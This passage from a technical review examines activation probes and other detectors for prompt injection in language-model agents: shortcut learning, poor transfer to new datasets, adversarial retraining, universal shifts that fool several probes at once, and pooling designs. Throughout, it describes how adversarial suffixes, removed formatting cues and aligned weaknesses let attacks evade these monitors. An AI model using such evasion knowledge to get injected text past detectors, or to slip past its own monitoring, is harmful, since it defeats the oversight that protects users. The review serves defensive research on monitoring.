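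The probe responded somewhat to content. The malicious version of a banner scored higher than the version with a harmless command in 18 of 20 pairs, with an overall AUROC of 0.718. An earlier control had misleadingly made the probe look specific to attacks, because harmless banners in another colour, length and style barely set it off (AUROC 0.537). Once Li and colleagues matched the colour and approximate length, the probe separated harmless commands from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.993.

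Li and colleagues also planted instructions in the page's text and in tool outputs. Four numbers about the conversation detected these injections with an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score is partly an artefact, because one of the numbers is the change in length from the clean version, which is zero for every clean example. A more informative test compares the malicious text with harmless inserted text of roughly the same length. The probes' AUROCs on this test were only 0.355 and 0.362, which means they tended to score the harmless text higher.

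Probes for harmful requests have similar problems. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful content of test prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes on three models still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy on two of the test sets recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied on phrasing.

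Public datasets make such shortcuts easy to learn. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that word counts alone predicted the labels in 14 public safety datasets, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. A probe that read all layers of Qwen2.5-7B needed only 32 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of 0.90 or more on seven of them.

Wu and Wei built new datasets from minimal pairs, texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. Their injection dataset places a harmful request and a harmless counterpart in the same email, web page or other surrounding text. The labels mark whether the request is harmful, so a probe trained on this dataset learns to detect harmful requests rather than the presence of an injection. The pairs still contained shortcuts, such as the word "never". Among about 520,000 pairs of requests, 13,896 more had "never" only in the harmful version than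 had it only in the harmless version. Editing reduced the difference to 7,377.

### Tests on unfamiliar datasets

Shortcuts matter most when the data changes. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text. In ordinary cross-validation, training and test examples come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with leaving out a whole dataset during training and testing the probe on it. The AUROC fell on all four models:

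| Model | Same datasets | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The individual results behind the averages vary widely. When InjecAgent was the left-out dataset, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Several datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier on Llama's activations identified a prompt's source 89.1% of the time. That does not prove that the probes rely on the source. A second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. Fomin examined the 50 most heavily weighted features and found that the weights of 14 depended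 strongly on particular datasets. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

The information about the source also overlaps with the information about attacks. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points on average. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on the LLMail-Inject emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent when the dataset-predicting directions were removed. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

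Adding an instruction to the prompt helps somewhat. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then removes the instruction, so the model's reply does not change. They held out each of 13 benchmarks in turn. Across the nine that contain attacks, the instruction raised mean AUROC by 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B.

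Most of this gain does not depend on naming the categories. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", with no explanation, raised AUROC by 0.036, 0.027 and 0.012. But on Llama, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the malicious-or-benign wording increased detection by 19.6 percentage points, while the A-or-B wording reduced it by 8.4. The benchmarks consist of single chat messages, so the result may not hold for tool outputs in long agent conversations.

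### From a shared shortcut to a shared failure

Removing a shortcut from an attack could lower several probes' scores at once without changing the planted request. In the two-number example, any probe trained the same way on the boxed attacks has a positive weight on the box. Removing the box shifts the activation by (0, −1), which lowers the score of each of these probes. The score of the probe with weights (4, 4) falls from 4 to 0.

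Kale and Vishwanath did not test an adaptive attacker, so this link between shortcuts and shared failure is an inference. But their results support the idea that probes learn the same shortcuts. They trained a separate standard probe for each of the six models, and every probe flagged 95% to 100% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

It is less clear that removing a shortcut would hide an attack. Without the marked block, the standard probe's AUROC against clean twins fell from 0.87 to 0.76 in familiar applications. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average gap between attacks and twins shrank from about 1.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. The standard probe therefore seems to have relied partly on the block. The probe with matched negatives kept its AUROC of 0.98 without the block.

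But at the default threshold, the standard probe still flagged 98% of plain-text attacks in familiar applications and 95% in new ones, so removing the block rarely evaded detection. The paper doesn't report how often agents obeyed the plain-text attacks. These attacks may be weaker without the block, which contains an instruction to carry out the planted task before the user's.

An attacker can exploit only the shortcuts that the planted text can affect. They can easily change formatting, but have little influence over how far a conversation has progressed when the agent opens a file. Redundant features may also protect the defender, since Fomin's classifier performed almost as well without 14 dataset-dependent features.

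The shortcuts in AgentDojo also do not explain the TaskTracker result very well. Adding a suffix makes a document longer, so a probe that used length as a sign of injection should have scored the document higher. Position in the conversation cannot explain the result either, because TaskTracker compares activations before and after the same outside text. If the TaskTracker probes shared a shortcut, it was probably wording or format.

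A probe that scores well on rewritten attacks may be relying on a shortcut. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly and kept the versions that compromised the agent. Their probes still reached AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But they did not select rewrites for low probe scores, and rewriting a tool output does not change its position in the conversation, which a probe could use as a shortcut.

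Training probes to work better on new data could also make it easier to fool several of them with one shift. David and Fomin found that, on Gemma, the average differences between malicious and harmless activations pointed in nearly unrelated directions for different attack sources, with a mean cosine of 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the mean cosine to 0.90, which helps a probe recognise attacks from a new source. But if five probes had equal margins and normal vectors with those cosines, the smallest shift that fools all five would fall from 1.70 to 1.04 times the length needed to fool one.

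Training on matched negatives (benign text formatted like the injections) would not remove the direction that useful probes on the same activation share, but it could make that direction harder to exploit. Once the probes ignore formatting, an attacker has to change how the model represents the request itself, which may stop the model from following the request.

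## Can retraining make the probes robust?

Adversarial training fits a classifier to examples altered to fool it. It targets evasion more directly than the matched negatives of Kale and Vishwanath, who reduced false alarms but tested no adaptive attacks. For injection probes, the main evidence is one experiment on Phi-3, in which retraining on real suffixes restored most of the lost detection but increased false alarms. It is much less certain that the retrained probes can withstand an attacker who targets them directly.

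### The worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each example. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the general form for linear classifiers. Label an attack y = 1 and a harmless text y = −1, so that the logistic loss for a score s becomes log(1 + exp(−ys)). If the attacker may add any shift d of length at most e, training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise the average of

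max log(1 + exp(−y(w·(h + d) + b))), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

For most classifiers, finding the worst shift takes a search. For a linear probe, a formula gives the answer. The quantity inside the exponential is

−y(w·h + b) − y(w·d),

and only the last term depends on d. Because log(1 + exp(z)) rises with z, the worst shift makes −y(w·d) as large as possible. Its maximum is e‖w‖, which the attacker reaches with a shift of length e, pointing directly against w for an attack and along w for a harmless text. The worst-case loss is therefore

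log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b) + e‖w‖)).

*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) derives the same result for several ways of measuring a shift. If the limit e applies to each number in the activation separately, ‖w‖ becomes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this form.

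In effect, adversarial training subtracts e‖w‖ from every margin. The probe with weights (2, −1, 0.5) has ‖w‖ ≈ 2.29, so with e = 0.5 it subtracts about 1.15. For the email with the planted line, the margin falls from 2 to 0.85 and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.35. For the ordinary email, the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.05 and the loss rises from 0.26 to 0.67.

Larger weights can't offset the deduction, because doubling w and b doubles both the scores and e‖w‖. An example stays correctly classified under every permitted shift only if it is more than e from the decision boundary. Training can therefore help only by rotating or moving the boundary so that more examples are that far from it.

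This limits how large e can usefully be. If only attacks shift, and e is at least the distance between the attack average a and the clean average c, the attacker can add c − a to every attack. Every linear probe then gives attacks and clean texts the same average score. Because the logistic loss is convex, its average over each class is at least its value at that class's average score. So no probe can have a lower worst-case loss than one with w = 0, which gives every input the same verdict. If attacks outnumber clean texts in the training data, that verdict is "attack". For the two example emails, the limit on e is 1.43.

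### Shifts in a few directions

The formula assumes that an attacker can push an activation in any direction, but text may reach only some of them. Suppose that every reachable shift lies in a subspace with a few dimensions, and let the columns of a matrix U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. The worst-case loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b) + e‖Uᵀw‖)),

where ‖Uᵀw‖ is the length of the part of w that lies inside the subspace. A probe whose weights are perpendicular to the subspace has no deduction at all. Reachable shifts leave its scores unchanged, however long they are.

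A probe that stops using the directions an attacker can change also loses any signal those directions carry. Suppose that a suffix can change only the first number in the example activations, (1.5, 0.4, 0.8) for the attack and (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) for the harmless email. A probe with w = (0, −5, 6) and b = 0.25 gives that number no weight and still separates the emails, scoring them at 3.05 and −3.05. But the distance between the emails, measured in the numbers the probe still uses, falls from 1.43 to 0.78. With noisier data, losing almost half the distance would cause many more mistakes.

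In the worst case, the reachable directions include a − c. A probe insensitive to them would then give attacks and clean texts the same average score.

### Perturbed activations and real suffixes

Rahman and Alouani tried two defences, both on Phi-3 only, that roughly match these two assumptions. For one set of probes, they altered the activations of poisoned prompts directly, using projected gradient descent, a standard way to find a harmful shift within a fixed limit. These altered activations need not be ones that any text could produce. For the other set, they made a pool of adversarial suffixes, appended one at random to training prompts, and trained the probes on the resulting activations.

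They tested both sets on poisoned prompts with ten suffixes that they had kept out of training. The table gives the range over the ten suffixes:

| Poisoned prompts with a held-out suffix | Original probes | Trained on perturbed activations | Trained on real suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five probes correct | 0.00–0.17% | 1.31–49.49% | 79.79–99.41% |
| At least three probes correct | 0.11–1.60% | 49.10–94.38% | 98.81–100% |

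The suffix-trained probes did far better on every suffix than the probes trained on perturbed activations. On average, all five suffix-trained probes were correct on 91% of prompts, compared with 33% for the other set. A working detector doesn't need all five probes to be correct. With a majority vote, the suffix-trained probes would have caught at least 98.81% of the attacks.

Rahman and Alouani suggest that perturbed activations may differ greatly from the ones a model produces when it reads a suffix. If so, training probes on perturbed activations would prepare them for shifts that never occur instead of the ones suffixes cause. This fits the geometry, because a perturbation limited only in length can point in thousands of directions, while a suffix may move activations in relatively few.

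A majority of the perturbation-trained probes wrongly flagged 81.58% of clean prompts. For seven of the ten suffixes, they flagged a smaller share of poisoned prompts. Much of their apparent success against suffixes therefore came from flagging most prompts, whether poisoned or clean.

Rahman and Alouani attribute the failure on clean text to the same mismatch between artificial and real activations, but the formula suggests another possible cause. At layers 0 and 7, these probes flagged every clean prompt and every poisoned prompt without a suffix, as a linear probe would if the permitted shifts were too long and the training data contained more attacks than clean texts. A smaller limit on their length might have produced a more useful probe, though it would not have made the artificial shifts more realistic.

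### The cost on clean text

Training on real suffixes also increased false alarms, though much less. These are the shares of clean prompts that each set of probes wrongly flagged:

| Layer | Original probes | Trained on perturbed activations | Trained on real suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.44% | 100% | 99.84% |
| 7 | 2.61% | 100% | 8.23% |
| 15 | 21.55% | 42.47% | 11.86% |
| 23 | 19.55% | 40.53% | 15.60% |
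| 31 | 6.94% | 70.79% | 17.69% |
| Majority vote | 5.68% | 81.58% | 14.75% |

The false-alarm rate of a majority vote rose from 5.68% to 14.75% with the suffix-trained probes. Detection of ordinary attacks fell only slightly, from 99.74% to 99.47%. If the same rates held for a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks, the retrained probes would raise about 90,000 more false alarms. Checking these at one second each would take about 25 hours.

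The layer-0 probe causes many of these false positives. After retraining, it flags 99.84% of clean prompts, so a majority almost always requires only two of the other four probes to flag the prompt. The layer-0 activation probably contains too little information for the probe to learn a better rule.

Of the other four probes, retraining made those at layers 7 and 31 worse on clean text and those at layers 15 and 23 better. The share of clean prompts that passed all four rose from 67.77% to 73.04%, so a system that blocked a prompt whenever any of the four flagged it would block fewer clean prompts after retraining.

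A defender could drop the layer-0 probe and require three alarms from the remaining four. Based on the published rates, those four probes raise about 53 false alarms per 100 clean prompts. The alarms fall on 27 prompts, about 15 of which set off at least two probes. These figures imply that three or more probes would go off on about 6% to 12% of clean prompts, so the false-alarm rate would fall to that range from 14.75%. The rule would still catch at least 79.79% of attacks with the hardest held-out suffix and at least 99.41% with the easiest.

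Lowering the threshold on the original probes would be simpler than retraining them, but it is unlikely to work as well. Even blocking on any alarm from the four later probes caught less than 5% of attacks with the main suffix, which suggests that the suffixes do more than reduce all scores by a moderate amount. Retraining evidently changed both what the probes respond to and how readily they respond.

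The retrained probes may have learned to respond partly to the suffixes themselves. Rahman and Alouani tested them on clean prompts, poisoned prompts, and poisoned prompts with a suffix, but not on clean prompts with a suffix, so a probe that had learned to flag strange strings of tokens would also have scored well. This shortcut would do little harm on ordinary traffic, where such strings are rare, but it would give no protection against an attacker who found an evasion that reads like normal prose. Adding suffixes to clean prompts in both training and testing would remove the shortcut and show how much the probes had depended on it.

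### Attacks aimed at the retrained probes

The held-out suffixes were new to the retrained probes, but they came from the same generator as the training suffixes, and the researchers had designed them to fool the original probes. An adaptive attacker would target the retrained probes instead. Rahman and Alouani say that they also tested such an attack and that the retrained probes resisted it strongly, but they give no success rate.

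The layer-0 probe makes their statement hard to interpret because it flags nearly every input. An attack that had to fool all five probes would almost always fail, even if it fooled the other four. Under a majority vote, the attacker could ignore layer 0 and fool only three of the remaining four. A convincing test would leave that probe out and report the share of attacks that fool the others and still work.

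A retrained linear probe still has a flat boundary, so a large enough shift against its new normal vector will still change its classification. The probe is robust only if no text can produce such a shift. Retraining on a pool of adversarial suffixes protects against only the directions those suffixes use, which leaves many others because an activation has thousands of dimensions.

Results for a related type of probe are discouraging. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that probes for harmful requests, retrained over more than 70 rounds, caught every earlier attack but still missed new ones. The attacker in those tests could add a suffix with freely chosen embeddings, so an attacker limited to real tokens might have run out of successful attacks sooner.

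*Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports a similar failure, followed by a partial success. Its defence is an overlay rather than a probe. An overlay is a small trained component that changes how a model processes text marked as outside data, so that the model can read the text without following instructions in it. The weights of the underlying model, Qwen3.5-9B, stay fixed. Before adversarial training, a white-box attacker broke the overlay on 36 of 50 test items (72%).

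The researchers first trained the overlay on a set of ready-made attacks. It learned to block those attacks, but new ones still worked. The attacker's success rate fell to a low of 28% and then rose again.

They had more success when they shifted the input embeddings at the injection's positions and computed new shifts at every training step. The shifts could be large enough to turn any token into any other, so they covered every text an attacker could write in those positions. After 300 steps, which took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs, the original type of attack broke only 7 of the 50 items (14%). On a strict reading, the model followed a planted instruction on just one or two of those seven. In most of the others, it printed the attacker's marker but didn't otherwise obey.

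The overlay also lost some accuracy in reading. The share of random token sequences that the model copied exactly fell from 92.7% to 28.0%. It still copied 98% of ordinary passages exactly, and the share of legitimate instructions it carried out fell only from 93.7% to 93.1%.

The protection also did not extend fully to other attackers. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning had ten attempts per item against a version of the overlay hardened in the same way. Automated judges counted the overlay as broken on 83.6% of 1,024 items, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the model had followed a planted instruction or accepted a planted premise on 31.4%. Most of these attacks used false statements, which the overlay does not try to stop.

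The embedding method avoids the problem that Rahman and Alouani suspect in their perturbed activations, because the model's own layers determine how a shift in the embeddings changes the activation a probe reads. For small shifts, the deduction from a probe's margin becomes approximately e‖g‖, where g = Jᵀw is the gradient of the probe's score with respect to the embeddings. Training would then make the probe less sensitive to changes in the embeddings, and the probe could stay sensitive to activation changes that no input to the model produces.

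The overlay's success may still not carry over to linear probes. An overlay changes the model's computation, while a probe can only reweight numbers the model has already computed. If some wording keeps an injection effective but moves its activation among those of clean texts, no choice of weights can separate the injection from the clean texts. The 70-round experiment also used embedding attacks, and its probes never became reliable. But those probes were retrained on a growing collection of past attacks, while the overlay was trained against a newly computed attack at each step. Training injection probes the same way as the overlay would show whether this difference in training matters more than the difference between probes and overlays.

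Training on more varied suffixes might also help. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that malware detectors' robustness carried over better to an unfamiliar attacker when they were trained on more diverse evasions. The retraining reduced the detectors' initial performance, as it did for the Phi-3 probes. A diverse pool for injection probes would need suffixes generated by several methods against several generations of retrained probes, along with evasions in ordinary prose.

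### Does hardening align the weaknesses?

Even if retraining makes each probe harder to fool, it could make several probes easier to fool with the same text. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found this kind of overlap in the weaknesses of image classifiers. They compared four ordinary classifiers with four adversarially trained ones of the same four network types. For every image, they mapped the points where a small change would raise a classifier's loss, lower it or have little effect.

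The maps had almost no similarity between two ordinary classifiers or between an ordinary and a hardened one, but any two hardened classifiers had maps with positive similarity, even when their architectures differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that training for robustness leads different networks to rely on similar parts of an image, which become their shared weak points.

Attacks also transferred better between hardened classifiers than between ordinary ones. The researchers limited changes to 4/255 of the brightness range, too little to ruin an image for every classifier. Attacks on one hardened classifier fooled another on 5.8% of images on average. Direct attacks on the hardened classifiers succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, so a transferred attack worked about 10% to 32% as often as a direct one. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network on every image but fooled the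 other ordinary networks on only 2.8%.

The risk for hardened classifiers is therefore still modest in absolute terms. It was far greater for purifiers, which try to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Attacks made against one purifier got past eight others on 58.0% to 96.2% of images, compared with 5.0% to 32.8% for basic attacks that ignored the purifiers.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks transfer best between adversarially trained image models. It offers a similar explanation, that adversarial training moves models towards meaningful features they share.

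Wang and colleagues exclude detectors from their claim because they expect a detector to behave like an ordinary two-class classifier and not show the same effect. It is unclear whether this reasoning holds for a hardened injection probe, which is a detector but is trained to give correct verdicts under attack, the objective that Wang and colleagues hold responsible for the alignment. Their results give a reason to test hardened probes for shared weaknesses, but they are not evidence that such probes have them.

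The Phi-3 results hint that the retrained probes might share a weakness, because their errors overlap more than the original probes' errors did. When at least one of the original probes at the four later layers missed an ordinary attack, an average of 1.23 of them missed it. For the suffix-trained probes, the average was 1.44 (6.49 misses per 100 prompts, spread over 4.51 prompts). The corresponding average for false alarms on clean prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.98. If the retrained probes made errors independently at the same rates, the averages would be only 1.02 for misses and 1.22 for false alarms.

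The retrained probes thus make more of their mistakes on the same prompts. They all trained on the same pool of suffixes, which may have taught them similar rules. But shared mistakes are weak evidence of a shared adversarial direction. A better test would compare the probes' traced-back gradients before and after retraining.

Hardening could still help even if it aligned the probes. Suppose that five original probes each need a shift of length 1 and that the cosine between any two of their normal vectors is 0.5. The shortest shift that fools all five has length 1.29. If retraining raised the individual length to 1.5 and the cosine to 0.9, the shortest common shift would have length 1.56, so the attack would still be harder than before. Alignment would do more harm to a defender who keeps one probe secret, because a text that fools the public hardened probes would be more likely to fool the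 secret one too.

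## Would a different probe design share the weakness less?

A hardened linear probe still has a flat boundary, so a given shift in the activations changes every input's score by the same amount. Other designs use a curved boundary, read more or different tokens, or use the model's attention instead of its activations. Each changes the geometry that lets one direction defeat several probes, but few have been tested against an attacker who knew their weights.

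### Curved boundaries

With a non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, the effect of a shift depends on where the activation starts. This can help the attacker. Suppose a probe flags every activation within a distance of 3 of a typical attack a:

s(h) = 9 − |h − a|².

For an attack at h = a + e, a shift d changes the score by −|d|² − 2e·d. The second term varies from attack to attack, but the first lowers every attack's score by the same amount, whatever the direction of d. Suppose the boundary is at distance 3 from a and each attack is at distance 2 from a. In 4,096 dimensions, a random shift is almost perpendicular to e, so it moves the attack across the boundary once √(2² + |d|²) exceeds 3, which takes a length of about 2.24. If the boundary were flat and at distance 1 from the attack, a random shift would typically need a length of 64 to cross it.

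Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a general version in the same 2017 paper as the flat-boundary theorem. Let r be the shortest change that takes an input to the boundary, and set its length to 1. The theorem assumes that a shift v can leave the label unchanged only if

κ|v − r|² + r·(v − r) ≤ 0,

where κ > 0 measures how sharply the boundary bends around the input. This must hold for almost every input and for all but a share β of the directions in some subspace with m dimensions. Then a single vector of length at most

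ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of inputs.

The proof again uses a random vector v of length ρ in the subspace. The left side of the condition becomes κρ² + (1 − 2κ)(r·v) + κ − 1. The first term is the same for every input and grows with the square of the length. The second term can be negative, but r·v is typically only about ρ/√m, so the first term outweighs it when v is moderately long. In the spherical example, κ = 1/6 and m = 4,096, and the theorem guarantees that a vector of length 2.70 fools the probe on 95% of attacks.

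The theorem makes no assumption about the normals, so inputs whose normals point in unrelated directions can still share a universal shift. It also gives one vector with a fixed sign, which is what an attacker needs.

The researchers tested the theorem on LeNet, a small image network. They averaged the boundary's curvature near 100 training images and kept the directions in which it bent most sharply around them. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. Such directions were rare, since the boundary was almost flat in most random directions. The most curved directions of LeNet and a second network, NiN, partly overlapped, which may explain why universal shifts transfer between networks. The researchers also think the subspace explains why retraining on altered images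 helps little, because a network that learns to resist some directions in the subspace remains vulnerable to others.

A boundary can also curve around the clean texts. A probe could pass only activations within a fixed distance of a typical clean text's activation and flag everything else. No single shift could then move two attacks into this ball if their activations were farther apart than its diameter. But if clean texts spread as widely as the attacks do, a ball large enough to pass them will also pass attacks shifted by the difference between the two groups' averages.

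It is unknown which way the boundaries of non-linear injection probes bend. Non-linearity alone did not protect the neural network of Tramèr and colleagues, which misclassified most digits under the average-difference shift. It also did not help against typing errors when David and colleagues compared two probes on the same activation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, typos reduced detection by 12.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 12.5 for the small neural network.

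### TaskTracker's learned distances

TaskTracker includes a non-linear detector alongside its linear probes. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a network that turns the activations from several layers into an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1. Each training example has three parts: the user's request alone, the request with a clean text, and the request with a poisoned text. Training pulls the first two embeddings together and pushes the third away from the first, a method called metric learning. The detector then compares the embeddings from before and after the model reads the outside text, and flags the text if the distance between them is too large.

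The region that passes is a cap on a sphere, centred on the user's own request, so it moves with each request. This removes the flat boundary and the constant score change. On four models with 3.8 to 47 billion parameters, the best choice of layers gave slightly lower AUROCs than the best linear probe (0.983 to 0.994, compared with 0.994 to 0.999).

The two hand-written evasions failed clearly against this detector, as the average distances show:

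| Outside text | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary injection | 1.30 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| Injection that tells the model to lie about it | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Injection presented as a step in the user's task | 1.18 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

An attacker with the detector's weights could follow the score's gradient back through the embedding network to the text, as with any other neural network. Rahman and Alouani attacked only the linear probes, so it is unclear whether their suffixes would also shrink these distances.

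Abdelnabi and colleagues found that long jailbreak prompts produced smaller distances than short planted tasks on some models, perhaps because a short command contrasts more sharply with the text around it. An attacker might therefore evade detection by using a very long instruction to reduce this contrast.

The distance also depends on how the model is told to treat the text. The researchers asked Mixtral to summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions meant for someone else. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt only described the text as a conversation, and 0.54 when the model was firmly told to ignore any instructions in it. The detector therefore seems to respond to instructions the model is likely to follow. If so, text that shrinks the distance may also make the model less likely to obey, but confirming this would require a test that measures both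 the distance and whether the model obeys.

### Reading after a fixed ending

The typo experiments by David and colleagues show how much a probe's results can depend on which token it reads. Their linear probe read the last token of the user's message at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets.

A typo's effect on the last token's activation depends mainly on how far away the typo is. An ordinary typo ten tokens earlier rotated the activation by 4.7°, while replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. For comparison, the activations of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° on average. The test edits therefore did most of their damage near the end of the message, through changes such as a typo in the last word or a different punctuation mark.

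The edits rarely changed how the models interpreted the message. An AI judge compared 594 pairs of replies from three models to clean and misspelled prompts, and found that both replies reflected the same intent in 94.6% of pairs. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe missed far more attacks than before. Its AUROC, the usual summary score, barely reflects this loss, falling only from 0.998 to 0.9925. Moving the threshold did not restore the original combination of detection and false-alarm rates.

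David and colleagues tried two remedies that still use a linear probe on a single token. In the first, they retrained the probe on messages with random typos. In the second, they added about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message and trained the probe to read the last of those tokens. The system then discards the added text and generates its reply from the original message.

| Linear probe | Detection, clean text | Detection, with typos | Loss |
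|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Retrained with typos | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Reading after a fixed ending | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

The fixed ending works because a typo's effect fades with distance, while the evidence of malicious intent remains available. The ending's last token draws on the whole message through attention, so one misspelled word has little influence on it. Unlike retraining, the fixed ending doesn't depend on anticipating the kinds of typo users will make. It added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

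The advantage did not carry over fully to new data. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time, the fixed ending raised detection on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%, averaged over the seven datasets that contained both classes. But typos then lowered detection by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points without the ending.

Resistance to typos is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. An attacker picks text for its effect on the score, while a typo, like random noise, is not aimed at the probe's weights. Even if distance shrinks a well-aimed shift to a tenth of its length, it can still lower the score more than a random shift ten times as long.

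TaskTracker's template already puts a few dozen tokens of fixed text between the outside document and the token that the probes read, much as the fixed ending does. Rahman and Alouani's suffixes still got past all five probes on more than 90% of attacks. David and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, and their malicious messages came from the user's side of the conversation, so their results don't cover optimised text or long tool outputs.

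### Pooling over many tokens

A probe can also combine evidence from many tokens (pooling). If it averages a score over n tokens and an edit lowers the scores of k of them by D, the average falls by kD/n. A typo that affects ten tokens in a 200-token message lowers the average by only D/20. If every second word contains a typo, the affected stretches overlap and cover nearly every token, so the average falls by almost D.

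Taking the highest score instead of the average helps with scattered changes, because a single undamaged token can be enough to raise the alarm. Attention pooling is a compromise that uses a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve the most weight. David and colleagues compared these designs on the two kinds of typo:

| Probe | Loss, about three edits near the end | Loss, typo in every second word |
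|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Attention pooling | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Highest scores (MultiMax) | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

The neural network with plain averaging was the best design against local typos and the worst against scattered ones. Someone who tests with only one kind of change could therefore choose the wrong probe.

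The pooled designs come from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their task was misuse by the user rather than prompt injection, but long documents raise the same difficulty for both. They first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector yⱼ for token j. A MultiMax probe then has several weight vectors v₁, …, v_H, called heads, and computes

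s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ),

so each head contributes its highest score anywhere in the text. A rolling-means probe computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. It responds to a suspicious phrase but is less easily set off by one odd token.

Averaging token scores can hide a short attack in a long text. Suppose an attack of 50 tokens, each scoring 8, sits among 900,000 harmless tokens that score −1. The average is −0.9995, almost the same as without the attack, while the maximum is 8. But with the maximum, any one of the harmless tokens can cause a false alarm. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, about 59% of harmless texts of this length would cause a false alarm.

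Kramár and colleagues found both effects. They trained these probes on short texts only, then tested them on inputs that included coding requests with an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise short attacks as stories:

| Detector | Long-text attacks missed | False alarms on long texts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
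| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Rolling means with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Better pooling nearly solved the long-text problem but made almost no difference to disguised attacks. One variant, which used attention pooling in training and a maximum when run, missed only 3.9% of the disguised attacks, but it raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless texts. The disguises were a mild test, since Gemini wrote each story in one attempt without feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

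A maximum has an advantage against suffix attacks, though. Information in these models flows only forwards, so a suffix cannot change the activations of earlier tokens and therefore cannot lower a MultiMax score. It can lower an average by adding low-scoring tokens, and it can influence the activation that a last-token probe reads. The suffixes that defeated TaskTracker could not lower the maximum over the planted instruction's own tokens.

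A maximum helps only if those tokens already reveal the injection before the model has read the rest of the document. Some evidence suggests they do. When Abdelnabi and colleagues recomputed TaskTracker's distance after each word, it began to rise as soon as the planted instruction started. But an attacker can still change the instruction's activations by putting text before it or rewording it. A maximum would force the attacker to use these harder methods, and it is unclear how much harder they are.

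### Detectors that read attention

A different kind of detector looks at which tokens the model attends to. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that some heads shift weight from the original instruction to a planted one. They call this the distraction effect, and it was larger for more successful types of attack.

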